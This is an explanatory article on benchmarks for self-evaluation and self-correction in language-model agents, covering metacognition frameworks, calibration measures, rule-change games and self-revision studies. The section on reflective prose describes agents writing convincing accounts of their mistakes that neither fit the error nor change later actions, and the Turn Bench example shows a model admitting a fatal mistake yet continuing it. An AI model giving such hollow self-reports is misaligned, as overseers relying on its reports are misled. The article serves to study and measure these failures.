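# Task environments that test self-evaluation and self-correction in language-model agents

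## What self-evaluation means for an agent, and what a success rate leaves out

Self-evaluation, in research on language models, is a model's judgement of its own answer, action, progress or chance of success. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now use these models as agents that search files, run programs or book flights over many steps, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Often nobody checks the steps in between, so anyone who relies on the work needs to know whether the agent can recognise that something has gone wrong, and whether it then does anything differently. Researchers have built various tasks to test both, but such tasks are hard to design because a language model can write a convincing account of its own mistakes without having examined them.

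### What an agent is, and what in it can change

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic writes of systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, give a description that is easier to test against: an agent is a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow (whatever determines which step runs next and when to stop). They write one run at a task as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), where each a is an action and each o is an observation, such as a tool's output or a message from the user. This sequence is the agent's trajectory.

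The observations in that sequence complicate the study of self-evaluation. A chatbot learns of its mistakes mainly from the person it is talking to, but an agent also receives error messages, measurements and rewards from its surroundings, as Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*. An agent that switches to another credit card after the message "payment not found" has responded to external feedback without needing to judge itself.

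Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they don't change in ordinary use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that many current systems learn only during training or "in context", meaning from the text in front of them. So anything an agent changes about itself during a task must be something other than its weights. For example, an agent that moves a customer's flight has a plan (find the reservation, read the fare rules, rebook), which it can rewrite when the rules forbid a change. It has notes in its context window, the text that the model can read at once. It may also have a memory, such as a file that outlasts the conversation; in Reflexion, a method from 2023, the agent stores a written lesson after each failed attempt. The flight agent can state a belief with a degree of confidence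 ("this fare allows cancellation, 90% sure") and state a different confidence later. It also has activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each piece of text, which change constantly and disappear when the context does.

All of these except the activations are text, so an experimenter can compare earlier and later versions. But a change in the text does not necessarily change the agent. Upreti and colleagues count a record as part of the agent's maintained picture of its task only when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. By that standard, an apology at the end of a log that no later step reads does not change the agent. They also distinguish a store from its use, since an agent can have a good memory file and still fail to reconcile new information with its contents.

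An agent self-corrects when its self-evaluation leads it to change an answer or course of action and the change repairs an error. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one does not count, nor does making a repair that the user dictated. In meta-reflection, the agent notices a pattern in its mistakes or in how it learns, and changes how it learns. Suppose the flight agent has offered three customers a change that their fare class forbids. Withdrawing the third offer is self-correction, while deciding to look up the fare class before proposing anything, and doing so with the fourth customer, is meta-reflection.

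In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that authors often use "metacognition" more loosely, for any revision of a model's output. They also report stricter usages. Fleig-Goldstein, for example, defines meta-reflection as a model's capacity to maintain its performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, in cases where it would otherwise do worse, and requires observable signatures of the change as evidence. An agent's statement that it has learned something is not enough to meet this definition, which starts from changes in the task, or the one above, which starts from the agent's mistakes.

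### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had terms for self-evaluation and self-correction long before language models existed. One is metacognition, which, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), covers the skills people use to plan their mental efforts, find their errors, revise their strategies and decide whether to accept a conclusion.

AI researchers still use a framework from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a study of how people judge and manage their own memory. The framework splits cognition into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a list of words. The meta-level contains a model of the object-level, including how the memorising is going, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. In monitoring, information passes from the object-level to the meta-level and updates the model. In control, the meta-level starts, continues,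 stops or changes what the object-level is doing.

Either monitoring or control can fail while the other works. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. An agent would show this failure if it wrote that its approach was not working, then issued the same command again. The opposite failure appeared in an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, who told college students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. On the test, the students recalled 49% of the items. One reading is that control worked, since the students stopped studying when they felt sure, but that the feeling was wrong.

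Nelson and Narens treat people's reports of such feelings as data that need explaining, and check them against something objective, such as later test performance. They compare this to the way a specialist in optics studies a telescope to find out what it shows faithfully and where it distorts, whereas an early astronomer took the view through it as true. A language model's "I am 90% sure" should be treated the same way. They also found that three kinds of judgement (how easy an item will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows something one cannot currently recall) do not correlate highly with one another. If models resemble people in this, a good result on one kind of self-evaluation task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

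In DeepMind's March 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues turn this psychology into a list of things to test. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on each. One of the ten is metacognition, which they divide into knowledge, monitoring and control. Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its own abilities, limits, memory and habits. Monitoring consists of having calibrated confidence, judging one's progress in learning, noticing errors, and judging where information came from (for the flight agent, whether a price came from the database or from a guess). Control consists of correcting errors and choosing a learning strategy. Self-correction as defined above requires both noticing errors and correcting them, while meta-reflection is closest to choosing a learning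 strategy.

That framework judges what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system can qualify without anything like a human feeling of doubt. Burnell and colleagues evaluate the whole system, including its tools, because they think the model alone no longer represents what people use. They admit that this causes problems, since a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can go online. Similarly, a test of whether an agent notices its bugs becomes a test of reading error messages if the agent can run the test suite. They list metacognition among the areas where benchmarks have large gaps. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, placed it among the five abilities with the widest gap and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

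### How an outcome-based benchmark scores a run

Most tests of agents check only the end of the trajectory. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It has a policy document and tools that read and write a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one shop task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts.

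The designers revised each set of instructions over repeated trial runs until only one final state of the database could be correct. For Mei Davis, the only correct change is to return the bottle. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is identical to the correct one and whether the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product.

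This grading is quick and hard to dispute, and it gives an agent no credit for eloquence, which is an advantage when the concern is empty reflection. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since the agent might have issued the return without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy requires. They also propose a stricter measure than the success rate, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task. gpt-4o, a model from 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

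Even pass^k is computed only from outcomes. A run in which the agent opens the wrong order, notices, and opens the right one can earn a 1, but so can a run in which it opens the right order by luck. A failed run earns a 0 whether the agent assures the customer that everything is fine or warns her that the refund may be wrong and that she should have someone check it, though she would much rather have the warning.

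### Two agents with the same success rate

A made-up example shows how much a success rate can leave out. Two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and each solves 60. After each task, an agent may flag its result as doubtful. One agent flags 36 of its 40 failures and wrongly flags 6 of its 60 successes. The other never flags anything.

| | Flagging agent | Silent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
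| Failures flagged (hit rate) | 36 of 40, or 90% | 0 of 40 |
| Successes flagged (false-alarm rate) | 6 of 60, or 10% | 0 of 60 |
| Wrong results among those left unflagged | 4 of 58, or 7% | 40 of 100, or 40% |

The two agents have the same success rate. But someone who accepts every result the flagging agent leaves unflagged will be wrong about one time in fifteen, compared with two times in five for someone who accepts the silent agent's results. If a supervisor has time to check 42 results, she can check the ones the flagging agent flagged and catch 36 errors. With the silent agent, she has to pick at random and can expect to catch about 17.

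The hit rate is the share of failures that the agent flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that it flags. Neither means much alone, because self-evaluation shows only in the difference between them. An agent that flags everything scores 100% on both, and an agent that flags 42% of results at random should score about 42% on both.

An agent can also state its confidence as a number, which is more precise than a flag. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. They measure the difference with two properties of stated confidence, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the results it gives 80% confidence are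 right. To measure calibration, they sort results into bins by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and success rate across the bins, weighted by bin size. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

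An agent can have either property without the other. Suppose the silent agent now reports 60% confidence after every task. It is right 60% of the time, so its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. An agent that reports 99% after each success and 95% after each failure has an AUROC of 1 but is extremely overconfident whenever it fails. If the flagging agent reports 20% where it flags and 90% where it does not, its average gap is about 4 percentage points and its AUROC is 0.90. (When confidence takes only a few values, AUROC depends heavily on how ties are treated. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so the flagging agent would get 0.81 and the silent agent 0.) For a single figure they use the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, with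 success as 1 and failure as 0. The squared difference averages 0.09 for the flagging agent and 0.24 for the silent one.

An agent's skill at a task can affect how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so psychologists also adjust for skill. Liu and colleagues describe a ratio, meta-d′/d′, that divides sensitivity in judging one's answers by sensitivity in giving them. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflected all the evidence behind the answers. The method usually needs a constrained answer format, such as a choice between two options, so it is awkward to apply to an agent whose output is a rewritten program.

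An agent's confidence can refer to the current step or to the whole attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent estimate, at every step, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything so far. The probability that the current step is correct is ill-defined in long tasks, because several different next steps may all be acceptable.

### Reflective prose without self-evaluation

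Language models are trained on a great deal of reflective writing, such as diaries, accident reports, programmers' explanations of their bugs, and students' essays on what they would do differently, and they can produce similar text on request. Scripted reflection is text of this kind that neither depends on what went wrong nor changes what the agent does next. It may read the same as genuine reflection.

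An agent's reflection can be useful even if the model learned it by imitating human text. Liu and colleagues report the view that models have no real metacognition, and that what looks like it is a by-product of replicating complex patterns in the training data. This may well be right about where the behaviour came from, but the person relying on the agent needs only that it find and fix the actual fault in its work. Upreti and colleagues similarly define their criteria by observable behaviour and make no claims about consciousness. A task does have to rule out reflection that only sounds like self-evaluation, and three kinds of evidence bear on that.

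A reflection should fit the error. If the flight agent booked the wrong day because it misread a date, then writing that it should have communicated more clearly doesn't fit, because that lesson would suit almost any failure in customer service. An experimenter can test for fit by changing the error, keeping the request to reflect the same, and checking whether the diagnosis changes. This is simplest when the experimenter planted the error and knows where it is. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) instead examines whether the attempt after a reflection repeats the original category of failure.

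Reflection should also change what the agent does later. Improvement on a second attempt is weak evidence of this, because second attempts sometimes succeed anyway. If each of the 100 tasks above had a 60% chance of success on any attempt, rerunning the 40 failures without reflection would be expected to repair 24 of them. Only improvement beyond this resampling baseline can be attributed to reflection. A more direct check is to delete the reflection, or replace it with one from a different run, and see whether the agent's next actions differ. An agent can also correct a mistake without writing anything about it, and a test that scores only reflective text would miss that correction.

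Finally, surface cues must not be able to explain the result. A surface cue is a feature of the task, such as its topic or length, from which anyone could guess the difficulty. Suppose the 100 tasks from earlier are 50 simple returns, of which an agent solves 45, and 50 complicated rebookings, of which it solves 15. If the agent flags every rebooking and no return, without checking its own work, it catches 35 of its 40 failures and flags only 15 of its 60 successes. Its hit rate of 88% and false-alarm rate of 25% look like good self-knowledge, but its flags don't distinguish successes from failures within either type of task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns of the same problem over the course of a run, where a pooled score mixes real foresight with the effects of task difficulty and the number of steps already taken.

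Research on animals met this problem decades earlier. Monkeys and dolphins that could decline a difficult trial seemed to know when they were unsure. Critics replied, as OECS recounts, that rewards after each trial could have taught the animals which stimuli to avoid, and computer simulations using simple association produced the same pattern of responses. Experimenters then separated the primary task, which they could score for accuracy, from a second behaviour that the animal used to regulate its answers. Experiments on language models can add another control by giving a second model the same task and output and having it guess whether the answer is right. If the second model does as well as the agent, the test gives no evidence that the agent has privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own internal state that an observer could not have.

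## Games whose rules change without warning

A game can test whether a player revises its beliefs without asking it to write anything about them. The experimenter lets the player learn what works, changes the rule without announcing it, and counts the losing moves that follow. Each loss is external feedback, but the player can't tell from a loss alone whether the rule has changed, it had misread the rule all along, or it was unlucky. It has to decide which is more likely, and its next moves show what it concluded.

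Since the 1940s, psychologists have used games whose rules change without warning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted several of them for language models in *Reflection-Bench*. They first presented the benchmark as a test of "reflection", a cycle of predicting, acting, noticing a surprise and updating. Their 2025 revision calls it a test of "epistemic agency", the ability to build, adapt and monitor beliefs about a changing environment. Three of the benchmark's seven tasks change the rules during play.

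### Card sorting

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sees a card such as "triangle green 4" and matches it to one of four cards on the table. A hidden rule determines whether to match by shape, colour or number, and the player learns only whether each choice was right. In Reflection-Bench the rule changes every 12 cards, running through shape, colour and number twice. Averaged across models, accuracy was 80% under the first rule (shape), 44% under colour and 26% under number, then 76% when shape came back. Most models kept sorting by shape whatever the rule was, which Li and colleagues call a "shape sink". The rise in the fourth block therefore came mostly from the return of the shape rule rather than from adaptation.

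Those models were from 2024 and early 2025. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on card sorting. In their version, five correct matches in a row complete a rule, and the score for that rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took, so ten guesses score 0.5. An unfinished rule scores zero. Eleven human volunteers averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves. On text, the best models reached or passed the human range. When the cards were pictures, weaker models still made many errors, most of them after finding the right rule, because they stopped following it or went back to a rule that the feedback had already eliminated.

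The instructions also affect what these games test. The Reflection-Bench prompt tells the player to maximise its accuracy without mentioning that the rule may change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a version in which players know that the rule may change, but not when or how. The best strategy is then to keep the current attribute after a reward and try another after a miss. A player can follow this strategy without having to suspect, unprompted, that something it learned is no longer true.

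### Reversal learning

A reversal-learning task has two options, one better than the other, and at some point they swap. In Reflection-Bench, one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap after 20 of the 40 trials. Since the better option also fails one time in five, a single loss is weak evidence of a swap. Most models repeated their choice after a win and switched after a loss, while a few kept choosing the old option. The scoring is odd because it treats the player's recent choices as an estimate of the reward probabilities. A player that always picks the better option is scored as if it believed that option gives a reward 100% of the time, so it loses marks even though it is playing as well as possible.

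In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran 250 trials with three newer models. Their game moves between three states, in which the first option is better, the two are equal, or the second is better. The state changes once the player has mostly chosen the target option, or after 16 trials. After a loss, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash switched options 21% to 24% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 4%, compared with 50% for people. When the states came in a fixed order, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept choosing the old option for about 7 trials after a reversal, DeepSeek-V3.2 for about 20, and people for about 3. The models had to answer with a single letter, so these figures describe play without written reasoning.

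Total winnings are a poor measure of how well a model adapts when the rules change. Pure guessing would win 125 of the 250 trials on average. In the fixed order, GPT-5.2 won 120 and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 84, but in a random order they won 131 and 118. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can play rigidly and still achieve a good total. The schedule partly explains this. In the fixed order, each uneven state favours the opposite option from the last one, while the random order favours the same option again a quarter of the time, which rewards a player who never switched. Wang and colleagues' definition of persistence also counts these returns, so the measured rise in persistence under the random order is partly an artefact.

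A player can also recover quickly in two ways, which Zeng and Wang (2026) separate in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. Their player learns whether to answer left or right to each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". At unannounced moments, all four answers reverse together. A player that has memorised four separate answers will get each word wrong once before it recovers, while one that has learned that the answers reverse together will make one error and then get the other three words right, although it has not yet seen them under the new rule. The trial immediately after the first error therefore distinguishes the two.

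In sessions that passed this test, people got over 90% of those trials right and models got about 80%. Much of this recovery is guaranteed because Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions by performance on that same trial, so the share of sessions that passed is more informative. That share was markedly lower for models than for people, even though the models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among open-weight models, it rose with size.

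### The meta-bandit task

In most of these games the player can only react to a change, but in the meta-bandit task the changes are predictable. The player chooses between two arms, named after the lever on a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each of 20 blocks of n trials, one arm always returns 1 and the other always returns 0, and the arms swap between blocks. The player learns from the prompt that one arm is rewarding on each trial, that it will see a 0 or a 1 after its choice, and that it should maximise its total, but not that the arms swap.

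Because the payoffs are certain, a 0 from an arm that was winning means that the arms have swapped, and switching corrects the error at once. Self-correction is therefore easy, but it is difficult to notice that the losses come at regular intervals and switch before the next one.

Suppose the arms swap every 4 trials for 40 trials, which makes nine swaps. One player starts on the paying arm and switches after every loss. It loses only the first trial after each swap, so it scores 31. A second player does the same for the first three swaps, works out the interval, and then switches on schedule without waiting for a loss. It loses only three trials and scores 37.

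A few careless moves can hide a six-point gap. The first trial after each of the six later swaps separates the two players completely, since the first player gets 0 of 6 right and the second gets 6 of 6. A player choosing at random would average 3 and would get all six right only once in 64 attempts. Counting switches in the middle of a block would also help, since a player that has learned the interval makes none.

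In the first version of Reflection-Bench, Li and colleagues set n to 3 and tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. All 13 scored 0, meaning that none showed any sign of having found the pattern. A model could still win many trials without finding it, since a player that starts with the correct choice and switches after each loss wins 41 of the 60. The models had to reply with only their choice, and Li and colleagues concede that this may have held them back.

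The revised version largely removes that excuse. It tested 16 models, and most of them also played with a prompt to think step by step. The arms now swapped every 2 trials, an interval at which switching after each loss wins only 21 of 40, hardly better than guessing. The models had plenty to gain from looking for a pattern, and still none found it. (The benchmark's overall scores, led by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 68.78, leave this task out.)

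In the first version, Li and colleagues concluded that meta-reflection, which they called a cornerstone of intelligence, was universally absent. In the second, they say that models struggle to abstract global patterns from experience and rely on short-sighted local adaptation, which is closer to what the task measured. The models did fail, but they are now about two years old, and the card-sorting results show how quickly such findings go out of date. Li and colleagues report no human scores on the task, so it's unclear how many people would find the pattern without a hint.

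A model could pass without considering its own way of playing. Its mistakes follow a pattern only because the paying arms do, so it could predict the next paying arm as it would extend a number series. I would therefore count the change of strategy as meta-reflection only in a weak sense.

### Turn Bench

Each choice in card sorting and bandit games is over in one move, so the player has no plan to abandon. Turn Bench (2026) adds a plan that the player may have to give up. It won the executive-functions track of the contest that Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, held to accompany the framework from Burnell and colleagues. Executive functions are the abilities people use to plan, hold back impulses and switch strategies. One of Turn Bench's two designers, zxsimon, describes the work in the blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*.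 The designers aim to infer an ability from what a player does, much as a wager can reveal confidence.

In the Farm Games, the player can spend each turn gathering resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them without further work. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a different strategy to reach it in time. In at least one of the four variants, the player isn't told of the change. The Battle Games are a simplified version of Pokémon, with three creatures on each side and a hidden table of which type beats which. Some variants change that table, and others change the opponent's pattern of attack.

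In one silent Farm Game, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote "This was a critical mistake" and correctly explained that it should have gathered gold early. Then it wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building, although it could still have recovered. This was a failure of control rather than monitoring, and a grader who read only the admission would have given the model full marks for self-evaluation. This is a single run, chosen because it is striking, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment. In its goal-commitment task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

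Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, failed differently in one run of a Battle Game. It found an ideal matchup on its third turn, then spent about ten turns retrying its other creatures and finding again that they were worse. Soon after it settled on the best one, the matchup table reversed, and it didn't explore again even though what it had learned was no longer true.

### Other reasons to fail

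A player can lose such a game because it forgets what happened, gets a sum wrong or doesn't try very hard, rather than because it is inflexible. zxsimon gives four design guidelines for excluding some of these other causes. The states and possible moves should be well defined. The set-up should be nearly trivial, with little skill to acquire, so that complexity doesn't hinder the player. There should be one clear winning strategy. That strategy should correspond to the ability being tested, and ideally the losing strategy should correspond to its absence. Five human testers found the games quite trivial, which suggests that the games' rules are not themselves the obstacle.

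Memory is the easiest to deal with. Haznitrama and colleagues give the model a record of all its past moves, so it can read them instead of having to remember them. They argue that card sorting still tests flexibility, because the current rule never appears in the record and the model has to infer it.

Arithmetic is harder to exclude from the Farm Games, which need a little of it. Some models reasoned badly at the start and had no chance of winning even before the goal changed. A fair measure of flexibility would count only the runs in which the player was still on track to win when the goal changed. To save money, the game engine already stops a game once no path to victory remains, and in the Farm Games it awards a win as soon as the player changes to the right strategy. According to zxsimon, models that changed correctly almost always went on to win. But awarding the win early would hide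 the fault that Haznitrama and colleagues saw most in weaker models, finding the right rule and then drifting away from it.

Low effort is the most awkward, because the right prompt can greatly change a score. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, of which only one group worked at any time. Group A worked first, then B. At turn 40 each run split into three copies. B kept working in the first, A worked again in the second, and C worked for the first time in the third. The only sign of a change was that calls to the wrong tools failed. The agents kept their full history. The middle columns show the share of calls that went to the working group after the split.

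| Model | B still works (control) | Back to A | On to C | Turns completed with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 39% |

GPT-5.5's share was 0.52 both after the return to A and in the control column, where nothing changed, so the 0.52 after the return doesn't show a failure to adapt. GPT-5.5 habitually called other groups alongside the working one, which was wasteful, but it still got most of the work done. MiMo-V2.5 did twice as well after the return to A as it did with no change, probably because it had never given up A. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest case of an agent hurt by a change.

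Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. On Ye's overall measure, which multiplies the shares from the successive stretches of a run, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models' scores barely changed. GPT-5.5's earlier low score was therefore not because it couldn't switch. Its high score doesn't show good self-evaluation, though, because Ye had already told the agent what a failure meant and how to respond.

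## Revising a first answer when no one says it is wrong

In the games of the previous section, a player could tell from its losses that something had gone wrong. An agent that has just worked out a refund or drafted a report often gets no such signal, but it can still review its work and decide whether to change it. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without external feedback. In a basic test, the experimenter collects a model's answers, asks it to reconsider each one, and compares accuracy before and after. Since 2023 such tests have produced opposite results, largely because experimenters gave the models different amounts of help between the first answer and the second.

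### Early gains and where they came from

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from exams in science, law, medicine and other subjects. Each model then reflected on the questions it had got wrong and tried them again. The reflections took several forms, such as an explanation of the error or a list of instructions, and every form raised every model's score. But the models saw the correct answers while writing their reflections. A program removed the answers before the second attempt, though Renze and Guven acknowledge that an explanation written this way can still point towards the correct one. Because only wrong answers got a second attempt, no score could fall.

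A year earlier, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had shown how much such help matters. They first repeated experiments that used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With up to two rounds of revision, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA after two rounds, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K.

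Guessing could account for most of the earlier gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model that learns its answer is wrong and guesses among the other four will be right a quarter of the time. If that guess is also wrong, a guess among the remaining three will be right a third of the time. Two rounds of guessing would fix half the errors on average, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reflection.

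Huang and colleagues found two further sources of apparent gains. Some experiments compared a method that generated many responses with a single response. When copies of one model debated maths problems, using nine responses per problem, they scored 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Other experiments began with a poor prompt. In a writing task from Self-Refine, an early method of repeated self-criticism, revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the revision prompt included instructions missing from the first prompt. When the first prompt included those instructions too, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

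Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded from such cases that a fair test should start from the best answer the model can give with the information that will be available during revision. They surveyed the field and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, after large-scale training for it, or on tasks that suit it unusually well, such as questions whose answers are lists that a model can check item by item.

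### The arithmetic of a second pass

Revision can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones, so its effect depends on how many of each there are. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of right answers that revision spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give this formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where they call 1 − h the confidence level and f the critique score. Suppose a model first gets 80 of 100 questions right, then changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones (h = 0.05) and corrects 15% of its wrong ones (f = 0.15). It loses 4 right answers and gains 3, so its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.79.

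Revision raises accuracy when it fixes more answers than it spoils. This happens when (1 − a)f > ah, or equivalently a < f/(f + h), where a is the accuracy of the first answers, f is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. If f is 0.15 and h is 0.05, the break-even accuracy is 0.75. At those rates, a model that started at 0.60 would rise to 0.63, and one that started at 0.95 would fall to 0.91. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that started at 0.80 would fall to 0.79 even though it is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it has four times as many right answers to spoil.

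Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these changes for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the combinations show the effect of the starting point:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-70B on yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|
| First accuracy (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
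| Right answers spoiled (h) | 44 of 230, or 19.1% | 159 of 2,921, or 5.4% |
| Wrong answers fixed (f) | 381 of 1,089, or 35.0% | 122 of 349, or 35.0% |
| Break-even point | 65% | 87% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models fixed 35% of their errors, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but only the smaller model's score rose. The smaller model's first score is suspiciously low. In the 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues, an older Llama model of the same size got 71.0% on the same benchmark at the first attempt. Much of the 25.5-point gain may therefore come from a poor first attempt, the flaw that Kamoi and colleagues' rule excludes.

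The more accurate a model is, the larger f (the share of wrong answers it fixes) must be relative to h (the share of right answers it makes wrong) for revision to raise its accuracy. At 95% accuracy, f must be more than 19 times h. More accurate models may also have a lower f, because the errors they still make are the hard ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8%.

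Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if h and f stay constant, accuracy after t rounds of revision is U − (1 − h − f)ᵗ(U − a), where U = f/(f + h). U is also the break-even point, so repeated revision moves accuracy towards it from above or below. The model in the example would go from 0.80 to 0.79, then 0.782, and eventually 0.75. The predicted curves closely matched the accuracy of several older models over five rounds. In these experiments a model saw only its latest answer, which helps to keep the two rates constant.

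The wording of the request can also change both rates. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to find faults, the share of wrong answers it corrected (f) rose from 29% to 49% on average over three benchmarks, but the share of correct answers it made wrong (h) rose from 9% to 32%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered f to 15% and h to 4%. The prompts mainly affected how willing the model was to change its answers. An experimenter who reported only f could therefore improve the result by asking for more changes.

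If a model resamples, meaning that it ignores its first answer and starts again, the formula gives an expected accuracy equal to its first accuracy, a, because the right answers that turn wrong are offset by the wrong ones that turn right. This is the resampling baseline when every answer goes through revision. If only the wrong answers go back, as in the earlier example of 40 rerun failures, the baseline rises to a + (1 − a)a for a model with the same chance a of success on every attempt.

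### People and models revising the same answers

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and models revise answers under the same procedure, the Human–LLM Reflection Framework. A person or model first answers a question with a brief explanation. The reviser then sees the question again with an earlier answer and its explanation, and can keep the answer or change it. In self-revision, the earlier answer is the reviser's own. In peer revision, people revise other people's answers and models revise other models' answers. In cross-agent revision, people revise models' answers and models revise people's.

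In the first of three tasks, the reviser read 908 film reviews and estimated each one's rating from 1 to 10. The second used 709 maths questions, each with a chosen answer that might be wrong, and asked which of four lines of reasoning best matched that answer. The third had 250 questions about the order of events, and a language model graded the free-text answers. The people were non-expert crowdworkers in India, about 10 to 15 for each task. The table shows the scores before and after revision.

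| | Film ratings (mean squared error, lower is better) | Matching the reasoning (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
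| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
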